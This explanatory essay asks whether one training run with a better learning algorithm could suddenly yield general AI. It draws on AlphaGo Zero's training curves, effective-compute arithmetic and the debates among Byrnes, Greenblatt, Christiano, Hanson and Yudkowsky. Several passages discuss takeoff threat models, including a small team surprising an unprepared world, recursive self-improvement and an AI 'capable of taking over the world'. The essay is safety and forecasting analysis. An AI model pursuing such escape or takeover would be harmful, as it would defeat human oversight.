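# Could one training run with a better learning algorithm produce a sudden jump to general AI?

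## What the question asks, and what counts as sudden

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by studying thousands of games between people, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. After 40 days, a larger version was stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

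In a sudden jump to general AI, a small group of researchers would find a better learning algorithm, start one training run, and within days or weeks have a system that had gone from knowing nothing to outperforming people at almost every kind of mental work. The alternative is a long series of smaller gains, in which whoever builds the first general AI improves on a system that was already close. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives a reason to expect the smaller gains. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first.

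AlphaGo Zero drew so much attention partly because accumulated human knowledge had seemed to matter a great deal in Go. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for an explosive rise in AI ability), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the program did not use centuries of Go theory and played better as a result. He also granted that AlphaGo is plainly not a general AI, and that people do something that makes them far more general.

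Definitions of general AI differ, and a single training run might produce a system that meets one definition but not another. The definition that best fits the question comes from Tom Davidson, who used the term in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to mean AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks. These include writing software, running a research project from first idea to result, coping with an unfamiliar problem, and working on one task for weeks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set a stricter standard. They required AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so a superhuman but expensive system would not qualify. The essay *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* equates general intelligence with learning fast. It estimates that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, learns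 more than 2,500 times more slowly than a person, and argues that over a month of matches a human player would find AlphaStar's weaknesses and come out ahead.

### How a program learns

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output, such as a board position into a move or a passage of text into the next word. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting those parameters, from the starting state to the finished system. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data or experience into adjustments. It includes the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the training objective, and the rule for each update. The data and the amount of computing are separate from the algorithm, and improving either can produce a better system while the algorithm stays the same.

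Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what people did or wrote. The original AlphaGo learned in part by predicting human experts' moves, and language models learn by predicting human text. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model nothing to copy, rewards the outcomes of the model's own actions, so moves that tend to lead to wins become more likely. In self-play, the program plays against itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

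The original AlphaGo combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the imitation in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. In their method, a network suggests moves for a position, and a search procedure uses the suggestions to look ahead and choose a move. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search chose and the eventual winner of the game. The search uses the adjusted network to play more games, and the cycle repeats. According to Silver and Hassabis, each cycle improves play by a small amount. The program's fast rise over three days is the sum of many small steps, so intermediate stages alone are weak evidence about whether an advance was sudden.

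### Three curves

Much of the disagreement about suddenness comes from people looking at different graphs. A *training curve* plots a single run's performance against the hours since it began. A *scaling curve* plots the final performance of separate runs against their compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The *historical record* plots the performance of the best system in existence against the date.

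Games are convenient for showing the difference because they have a common measure of strength, the Elo rating. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected share of the games of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400.

In an invented game, a good club player has a rating of 1,500 and the world champion 2,900. Laboratories have released one program a year, with ratings of 3,000, 3,100 and 3,200. In the fourth year, a laboratory starts a 30-day training run from random play.

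| Curve | Horizontal axis | Invented ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Training curve | Days since the run began | 0 at the start; 1,500 on day 1; 2,900 on day 3; 3,300 on day 30 |
| Scaling curve | Compute used by separate finished runs of the new program | 3,100 with 1 unit; 3,200 with 10 units; 3,300 with 100 units |
| Historical record | Year | 3,000; 3,100; 3,200; 3,300 |

The new program is rated 100 points above last year's, the same gain as in every previous year, and last year's program would still win about 36% of the games against it. But the new program goes from club player to world champion in two days of training, so anyone who watched only that run would call it an explosion.

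The table also shows why hours within a run are a poor proxy for compute. By day 3, the program has used 10 of its 100 units of compute and plays at 2,900. A separate run planned for 10 units finishes at 3,200. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, gives two causes of such gaps. Developers usually shrink each adjustment towards the end of a run, which raises performance late, and a network sized for a long run is too big for a short one. Both can make the returns to compute look higher within a run than they are.

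AlphaGo Zero's curves differ in the same direction as the invented ones. It gained thousands of points during its run and finished a few hundred above AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version. Language models have steep training curves too. Each one starts with random parameters and can write essays and code by the end of its run, but few people call every new release a jump for that reason. A steep training curve still matters to the people running the training, because it limits the time they have to notice what the system can do. To judge whether the finished system is far ahead of everything before it, we have to look at the historical record.

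### Effective compute

General ability has no equivalent of an Elo rating, so researchers often measure an advance by the amount of compute that would have produced the same improvement. A new method's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. A newsletter essay from the research organisation Epoch AI defines effective compute as that multiplier times the training compute actually used.

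Suppose last year's best model took 10^25 operations to train, and a new method reaches the same performance with 2 × 10^24, so the multiplier is 5. If the laboratory now trains the new method with 4 × 10^25 operations, the effective compute is 5 × 4 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^26. The old method would have needed twenty times last year's compute to match the new model's performance.

A large compute multiplier is weak evidence of a better learning algorithm unless the comparison holds the data fixed, because better data reduce the compute needed too. The Epoch AI essay suggests that data account for most recent gains. The multiplier can also depend on scale. A hypothetical method might cut the compute needed by a factor of 5 at 10^25 operations and 50 at 10^27, so a small experiment would greatly underestimate its benefit at larger scales. Some methods reduce the compute needed for an existing ability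 without extending it. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can cut the compute needed to match the larger model many times over, but it doesn't produce abilities beyond the larger model's.

### How large a step counts as a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published in 2018 by the research group AI Impacts, measures a step by the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. In the invented game, if the previous best program stood at 3,200, a program that finished at 3,400 would represent two years of progress in one step.

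Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress works only if earlier systems already had a score on the measure. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter. The number in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress at once but isn't an interesting jump. The number of general AIs will also go from zero to one, however AI develops. A leap in one skill also need not mean a leap in the ability to do a whole job, because by the time a system reaches human level at everything the job requires, it will probably be far past human level at some part of it.

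In 2025, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, debated with Steven Byrnes how suddenly general AI might come. He counted as a huge jump anything at least as big as two years of overall AI progress, which he put at perhaps 400 times the effective compute. At a steady rate, that is 20 times a year, because 20 × 20 = 400. The calculation above, with a multiplier of 5 and four times the compute, would thus describe one ordinary year, and a huge jump would be at least two such years of progress between the best earlier system and a single new one. Elsewhere Greenblatt uses about 15 times a year, or 225 times over two years, so the 400 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

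The method and data would have to supply a 400-fold gain if the new run uses the same compute as the best earlier one, or a 100-fold gain if it uses four times as much. The Epoch AI essay's best guess is that algorithms and data together improve by a factor of 10 a year, and at that pace a 400-fold gain takes about 2.6 years. But the essay's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year, and across that range the same gain would take between about a year and a half and almost nine years. So nobody can say very precisely how extraordinary such an algorithm would be.

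Greenblatt cautioned that his figure might not be meaningful, because current approaches may have qualitative limits. Effective compute measures how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method cannot match it at any scale, the multiplier is infinite, whether the new ability is modest or enormous. An alternative is to count the years of progress on a measure that applies to both systems, such as a rating or the length of the tasks they complete, but this doesn't work if every earlier system scored zero. People who expect a new kind of learning algorithm tend to expect this kind of case, so their prediction is hard to score in units of compute.

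### A jump and an acceleration

AI progress could also become very fast without a jump. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do all of AI research develop better systems, which then develop even better ones. AI Impacts notes that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one from outside. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep to ski down.

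Greenblatt's median guess is that the first year after AI fully automates AI research would bring about five years of progress at the earlier rate. If a company finished a new model every two months during that year, each would be about ten months of progress ahead of the last, which is well short of a jump. If it finished only one model that year, that model would be five years of progress ahead of the last, and this would look like a jump even though no single algorithm caused it. Distinguishing this from a jump that a single algorithm did cause requires knowing what happened between the two models.

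Outsiders often can't tell whether progress was sudden, because laboratories keep some systems to themselves. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks how good DeepMind's second-best attempt at AlphaGo was, and how many designs the company threw away. Steady progress inside the laboratory would look like a sudden jump to everybody else. The same problem came up in 2026 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. When the unreleased models are included, the data no longer fit that explanation and instead show a faster rate of progress.

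The commentary was discussing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It judged that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate in full. If the estimate is right and carries over to effective compute, a gain that would have taken two years at the 2025 pace now takes about one, so any report of a two-year jump needs to specify which years' pace it uses.

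An acceleration could also lead to a jump, because AI systems that do research might find the better algorithm. Greenblatt lists the automation of AI research among the things that make a sudden large advance more plausible.

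## The argument that one run could cross the human range, and the replies

Yudkowsky had been arguing about sudden AI progress for almost a decade when AlphaGo Zero appeared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to develop as the Industrial Revolution did, with many people improving many technologies over decades and each invention making others possible. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might get far ahead of the rest of the world, mainly by improving itself.

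They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Hanson gave little weight to architecture and a lot to accumulated knowledge and to specialised components that many companies would develop and exchange. Yudkowsky pointed to people and chimpanzees, where a change in architecture seemed to have made a large difference. Hanson thought this was a one-time gain, because the human brain made it possible to accumulate culture, and culture accounted for the rest of the difference.

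Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had simplified the program by using a single network in place of the two in earlier versions, one of which proposed moves while the other judged positions. It played on just four of Google's AI chips and needed no components from an industry of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far stronger than them, without any AI improving itself. He admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can produce its own experience. But he argued that anyone who relied on that difference now had to assume that even a very fast thinker can learn some facts about the wider world only slowly, and that AI could not quickly absorb those facts from people, as people do from one another.

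Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system's abilities could outgrow those of the rest of the world combined, over a range of tasks as wide as the economy. He counted AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple tools that beat people at something, such as sorting procedures and linear regression. Software that does many things, such as an operating system, combines many tools, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the combination.

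Hanson's deeper reason was his view that in nearly every field, most of the value comes from many small advances. He calls progress lumpy when a few big advances supply most of the value instead. A firm can leap ahead with a single product because the product does one thing. A nation's economy combines thousands of products, so it grows much more smoothly, and an AI that could do nearly all mental work would be more like the economy than the product. One big advance in one game should therefore change an estimate of lumpiness only a little, just as one big earthquake only slightly changes an estimate of how often earthquakes happen. He granted that two in a row would count for more.

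In 2018 he proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. The distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year, so if AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be more concentrated than those of other fields. He later conceded that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case every field would look alike however lumpy it was.

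AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he still thought AI was probably at least a century away, and unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. A century now looks far too long. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of the essay also fitted the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard architecture and a lot of compute beat many kinds of specialised programs. This counts against Hanson's idea that broad ability needs a complicated assembly of tools. It counts much less against his idea that no single team gets far ahead, because simple methods are also easy to copy, and several laboratories now have language models of similar strength.

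### The cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists

Yudkowsky's essay drew a lesson from Go but didn't describe how a general system would come about. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute and studies how the human brain learns, described a route in much more detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes, though he doesn't defend the belief in the essay, that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning able to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He argues about what would follow if superintelligence came from another paradigm, meaning a family of AI systems that get their abilities in a fundamentally different way.

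Byrnes's evidence that a better learning algorithm exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of nerve cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning. Nobody knows how it works. Dozens of theories of what the layers do contradict one another, and researchers have built only toy simulations from them. A correct and complete theory would be a recipe for a program with the abilities of a cortex, so at least one very powerful algorithm remains undiscovered.

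Readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform can apply the argument to the whole brain. The brain's design has to fit into a rather small genome, and it changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. People with that same design, unmodified, went on to develop farming, science and computers. Eight billion people now share basically one design, and a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects general AI to learn new jobs in the same way, without a separate development project for each one.

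Some commenters on the essay thought that AI researchers already had most of this algorithm. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has basically worked out many of the cortex's secrets. The same commenter noted that several newer architectures match the transformer, the standard design for language models, but don't perform much better, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deep beneath the cortex), thought the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing. On this view, language models lack an equivalent of the deeper structures, and general AI will look like a language model with additions. The brain's existence proves that an algorithm with these abilities is possible, but it doesn't show how far today's algorithms are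 from it.

Another objection is that if a far more powerful paradigm were possible, somebody would probably have found it already, since it would be worth so much money. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly when they could have arrived many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase and the bat are weak comparisons for AI, because hardly anybody was looking for them, while thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better learning algorithms. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

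### Why it might be useless until shortly before the end

An undiscovered algorithm could still be developed gradually. To argue for a sudden jump, Byrnes has to explain why early versions of the algorithm would not be worth much, and he bases his explanation on imitation.

A language model quickly acquires a great deal of human ability by learning to reproduce human text, but Byrnes thinks existing human knowledge then acts as a natural limit. A brain-like learner doesn't acquire ability by reproducing human text. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, which had to work its way up from random play. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman afterwards takes very little. He also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which was created by children who had no grammatical language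 around them. A language model trained on data with no grammatical language would not start producing any.

Because language models already do a lot, such a learner would have to do impressive intellectual work that they can't before many people used it or believed in it. Byrnes cannot think of any ingredient that a brain-like AI would need to become superintelligent but not to reach that earlier threshold. So by the time the learner first looked relevant, most of the research needed for superintelligence would already be done.

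Greenblatt replied in the comments that almost any paradigm lets developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning. Brains may not imitate much, but a developer could modify the brain's algorithm and add 10^26 operations' worth of imitation on the best data available. A half-finished version of the new algorithm might also work when combined with a language model. He expects companies to try both because they want early returns, and the result would be useful sooner, and at a lower level of ability, than anything Byrnes describes. Go has a precedent for both views, since the original AlphaGo imitated human games before using reinforcement learning, while AlphaGo Zero learned without human games.

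Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. Normally she asks what he means. If her brain contained a module that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, she would probably learn less. Being able to predict what Bob would say helps her, but Byrnes doesn't count prediction as imitation. He therefore expects a system that includes imitation to be no better than a language model. Greenblatt thought this answered the wrong question. He argued that people do learn from what others do, whatever one calls it, and that developers need only find some way to use human data, without inserting it directly into the brain's own procedure. Greenblatt's argument is stronger because a crude reflex is only one of many ways to use a large collection of human work, and developers can try the others.

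Another commenter pointed out that even a learner that does not imitate may slow down around human level. People learn most of what they know from other people, and an AI that learned the same way would have less to learn once it had caught up with its teachers. The human range, from an ordinary practitioner of a skill to the best person in the world, might also be so wide that crossing it takes a long time by any method.

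Byrnes suggested, with the caveat that the analogy was imperfect, that language models compare to the next paradigm roughly as older Go engines compared to AlphaGo and its successors. The older engines played quite well, and language models are already within the human range in many respects. Greenblatt replied that, by this analogy, language models would automate a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm arrived, and the new paradigm would then take a year or two, and vast amounts of compute, to beat the best people. That would be very different from a small team with a few chips surprising an unprepared world.

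Better language models have a further consequence that neither of them drew. As the models improve, a new kind of AI has to do more before it impresses anyone, so less distance remains from that point to superintelligence. That makes Byrnes's short interval more likely to be right. But it also makes the jump smaller, because the jump is measured from the best earlier system of any kind, which by then would be a very capable language model.

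### Thirty person-years, and what could slow them down

Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and development (30 would be fifteen people working for two years). He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario built around language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes argues that human level would not be a natural stopping place, because developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster, give it more intellectual curiosity than most people have, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. Christiano's line of thought suggests the objection that developers could use all of these before human level to make up for whatever the algorithm still lacked, leaving none to cause a burst afterwards. Byrnes replies that progress could be gradual only if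 the system lacked some ingredient that people could not supply even after hundreds of person-years of trying. Without that ingredient, the system would have to be able to do impressive things but not reach superintelligence. He doesn't see what that ingredient could be. If researchers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would make sense once somebody understood the outline.

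Greenblatt suggests that the first workable version of a better learning algorithm might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and that it would take a while to bring that down to the brain's level. An algorithm with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to get from the basic idea to the current systems.

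Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by keeping small changes that help, the algorithm in the human brain must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared, before the later parts existed. If there are 20 such parts, each hard to discover, researchers who had found some of them might have a general AI that was very expensive to run, or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker, and they would still have a lot of work to do. The commenter admitted that one part could provide most of the value.

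Byrnes accepted that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, but said that this did not weaken his claim. He argued that many parts of the brain are essential for general intelligence, and that a system without them would not only lack general intelligence but also be unable to do anything that language models can't. Another commenter added that people who copy a finished thing need not rebuild it in the order in which it developed. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step from cruder working machines, but somebody who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Rat brains may also already contain all the fundamental insights, and the evolutionary changes between rats and people may have solved problems such as blood supply, which a researcher can solve by buying more chips.

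The evolutionary argument seems to rule out an algorithm that is worthless until it is complete, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company would notice a partial version. A part of the algorithm that helped an early mammal find food was useful to the mammal, but a program with the same ability would attract little attention in a world with good language models.

A fairly small change to an ape's brain eventually led to spaceflight, which looks like a jump in ability. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting for the ability to do science or build industry, so nothing pushed chimpanzees to be as good at these as their brains allowed. He argued that developers do select for usefulness, and will try to make every intermediate system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that it doesn't matter what natural selection was selecting for.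 He argued that the human case shows that designs exist in which a small addition brings ability across a huge range of tasks, and that AI developers might come across one too. Christiano's reply explains why AI need not repeat the human jump, but doesn't rule out that it will.

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note on algorithmic progress. Many people believe that language models have improved through a long series of algorithmic gains adding up to many orders of magnitude, and they expect the same of any successor. Byrnes thinks this account is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to language models' dependence on data and compute, which he thinks a brain-like AI would not share. Experimental measurements bear on his claims about language models, but his claim about brain-like AI is a prediction, since nobody has built one.

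### Cheap training and the single run

Byrnes also expects the new paradigm to need very little compute. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. He thinks such an AI, using a thousandth of the compute that went into training language models in 2022, could do things no language model can. Training GPT-4, his reference point, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10^22. He does not defend these figures in the essay. They rest on his opinions about which computations the brain performs.

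He imagines a team with something like ten H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, and expects a training run from random connections to adult human level to take perhaps a couple of weeks. People take decades, but he assumes that faster hardware, parallel learning and removing human inefficiencies would speed things up by a factor of 100 or more. Twenty years is about 1,040 weeks, so a factor of 100 would reduce it to about ten weeks, and two weeks would require a factor of about 520. The argument doesn't depend on this difference, because ten weeks would still be short compared with most research projects.

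If the remaining research takes between zero and 30 person-years and each training run takes weeks, Byrnes estimates that AI would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in no time at all. He would not rule out that the first run to produce a clearly relevant AI also produces superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. This would not require an AI to improve itself. Self-improvement might shorten the period, but he considers it a side issue because an AI that could do excellent AI research would already have the general ability that matters.

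Byrnes describes an AI that might finish training without ever having come across cryptocurrency, but could then spend a day reading about it and trying out the code, and end up understanding it more deeply than any human expert. This partly answers the objection that AlphaZero could learn so fast only because a game needs no information from outside. The answer is strongest for subjects that an AI can study from text and code. In biology or engineering, testing an idea often takes an experiment, and a better learning algorithm can reduce the number of experiments but can't make cells grow faster.

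Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a much larger computing cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He put the compute of a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. A learning algorithm 1,000 times less efficient would need 3 × 10^26 operations and cost about $200 million, which a large laboratory could afford but a small team could not. If efficiency improves gradually, the laboratory can therefore train a working system before the small team can afford to. He also estimates, partly from AlphaGo Zero's training curve, that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

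Byrnes can avoid this only if the first working version is already close to the brain's efficiency, or if a handful of people can close a thousandfold gap within a year or two. He thinks researchers would make the easy efficiency gains early, while the paradigm still looked irrelevant, because nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months' work could make it much shorter. That is plausible for gains that show up in toy models. But Greenblatt argues that large clusters will be available throughout, and people who have them do not usually wait for an algorithm to need less compute.

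Christiano had raised a more basic objection in 2018. Machine learning systems often go from very poor to excellent within days of training, but he thought this had almost no bearing on how suddenly general AI would arrive. He argued that the suddenness depends on how much better the new system is than the one its developers could have trained six months earlier. If a developer can train an AI capable of taking over the world for a given sum, then someone could probably have spent half as much six months earlier to train one capable of transforming the world, and six months of profits would have justified the spending.

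This objection defeats any argument that infers a sudden jump to general AI from AlphaGo Zero's three days of training alone. It is less effective against Byrnes, because he gives reasons why the system from six months earlier would have been unimpressive and unprofitable. If training is cheap, the developers don't need early revenue to pay for more chips, and their engineers would rather improve the system than prepare it for customers. He thinks superintelligence might well arrive while the developers are still testing. But he also expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method is known. If runs are that cheap before the method is complete, many groups can try partial versions, which makes it more likely that some will find and publish intermediate systems.

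Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that an earlier system with nearly all of the technology may have hardly any of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons, and grows if each leads to 1.001. So the precursors that Christiano expects could all exist and still give little warning. These examples show that such thresholds occur, but not that general intelligence has one. To argue that it does, Yudkowsky relies mostly on the difference between chimpanzees and people.

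### The probabilities they give

Greenblatt gave his estimates in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* in 2025, and each applies to a different event.

| Greenblatt's estimate | Event | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% | A small team with less compute than 32 H100s provide builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks | Before any larger, better-resourced group has created powerful AI, and assuming that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a sustained period |
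| About 10% | A new paradigm or a large piece of algorithmic progress causes a jump of at least two years of overall AI progress | Before AI can fully automate AI research |
| About 20% | A jump of the same kind and size | At any time before AI is wildly superhuman |
| About 65% | Language models, including those with reinforcement learning added, basically scale to general AI or to full automation of AI research, as the key paradigm | If general AI arrives before 2035 |

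The 3% covers a much narrower event than the 10%. If a large laboratory found a better algorithm and made a two-year jump in a three-month run, that would count towards the 10% but not the 3%. Greenblatt said he would go slightly above 3% in a real forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely. He was also unsure of the 65%, though he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He guessed only about 30% for superintelligence made basically by scaling language models. He also thought people working on AI safety somewhat underrate sudden large advances.

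He saw another way AI could cross the human range quickly. He estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance, the distance from the median person to someone better than 84% of people. He could easily imagine this rising to between four and six standard deviations by the time AI is general. An ordinary increase in compute would then make a system better than the best people within months, or maybe weeks, without a new paradigm.

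Greenblatt didn't think events so far had refuted the small-team scenario, but he counted the huge investment in AI as evidence against it. People who expected gradual progress had predicted such investment, while the sudden view implied almost nothing about it. He put the strength of this evidence at about two to one, so someone who started at even odds should now give the sudden view about a one in three chance, while someone who started out very confident would barely move.

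Byrnes would not rule out one run crossing the human range, but he gives no percentage. His range of 0 to 2 years is the time from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence. He separately guesses that the paradigm will take "probably 5 to 25 years" to arrive, which from 2025 means between 2030 and 2050. He supports the early end by noting that only five years separated the first large language models from GPT-4, and the late end by noting that hard problems can stay unsolved for a long time. Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, once gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, which he defined as a year in which world output doubles without a complete four-year doubling before it. That definition would also cover an acceleration in which no single system jumped ahead.

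In February 2026, Byrnes discussed the intervening progress with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Liron, a software engineer, said that he now hardly looked at his own code and that AI was completing many-hour tasks. Byrnes said he had never had a strong view on how far language models would get, but would have guessed lower if forced to. He withdrew his earlier prediction that they would plateau, since chess engines also keep getting better at chess without becoming general. He still expected language models to remain weaker than a human brain in some respects, and to struggle more the further they got from their training data. In a later comment under his essay, he wrote that he stood by what he had said about the research needed between the first impressive result and superintelligence.

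### The Riemann hypothesis, solved

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, his favourite example of a problem that might simply be hard, to answer the argument that a better learning algorithm can't exist because somebody would have found it. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Asked to imagine companies spending billions of dollars on it, Byrnes said that they might have solved it by now, but not necessarily. He added that a proof can be very hard to find and still be elegant. A proof made with AI settled the problem soon afterwards, in November 2026.

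The proof supports the limited point he was making, since able people had missed it for more than 160 years even though finding it would have brought fame and a million dollars. But the comparison is still flawed, because the prize goes only to a complete proof, while a learning algorithm that is most of the way to the brain's may be worth a great deal of money. The disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt is about whether it would be.

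His view of language models fares worse. In 2025 he expected them to remain productivity aids, like search engines and programming tools, and not to become autonomous researchers. The leading AI systems of 2026 are descendants of those models. He had also said in February that language models struggle with things no person has written down, and no one had ever written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. How much this counts against him depends on how much of the reasoning came from the AI. It doesn't refute his claim that language models will fall short of general AI, because his test for general AI is founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Running a company has no fixed statement to prove and no procedure for checking the answer.

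The result has more bearing on who will find the next paradigm. Byrnes predicted that people would find it, with language models as a helpful tool, but he wasn't sure he would care if he was wrong, because he was worried about the world afterwards. Who finds it does affect the size of the jump, though. If AI systems are good enough to discover the algorithm, they will already be doing much of the world's research when it arrives, and the new system will have to be far better still to be two years ahead of them. The algorithm could also arrive sooner than his estimate of 5 to 25 years. But the search would be slower than a search for a proof, because a computer can check a finished proof step by step, while a proposed learning algorithm has to be tested in training runs. If the algorithm's advantage appears only at large scale, those runs will be expensive, however quickly an AI can come up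 with proposals.

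## What the training curves of game programs show

Byrnes and Greenblatt draw opposite conclusions from DeepMind's game programs. Byrnes infers that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes little work, while Greenblatt concludes from AlphaGo Zero's training curve that it took a good deal of compute. DeepMind published enough detail about the training to check both claims.

### The training loop

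AlphaGo Zero's network takes as input the arrangement of stones now and over the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. It has two outputs, both useless at the start of training. One is a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass), and the other is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

Silver and colleagues used a method called tree search to look ahead. To choose one move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each following a single line of play from the current position. At every position along the way, it picks the move with the highest value of

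Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, T is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. Q is the average of the network's winner estimates over the positions that followed the move. The second term is large for moves with a high P and a low N. As N grows, that term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

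In a hypothetical position, the network assigns a probability of 60% to a quiet move and 10% to an aggressive one. Most early simulations follow the quiet move, but they reveal a strong reply to it, so its average value falls and later simulations switch to the aggressive move. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations try the aggressive move, the search assigns it a probability of 1,200/1,600 = 75%.

The program plays the whole game against itself this way. It stores every position with the search probabilities π and the final result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

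(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's estimate of the winner and p its move probabilities. The first term penalises wrong guesses about the winner. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search, so in the example it pushes the aggressive move from 10% towards 75%. The third keeps the parameters small (its c is a different constant). With the adjusted network, the same 1,600 simulations find better moves than before, and these become the next targets. The final result comes from the rules of Go and not from the network, which gives training a way to correct a network that keeps misjudging some kind of position.

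After every 1,000 updates, the new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. Winning 55% of games corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points.

### Two runs

Silver and colleagues ran the loop twice, starting from random play each time. The second run used a network with twice as many blocks (small groups of layers).

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
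|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Updates, each on 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
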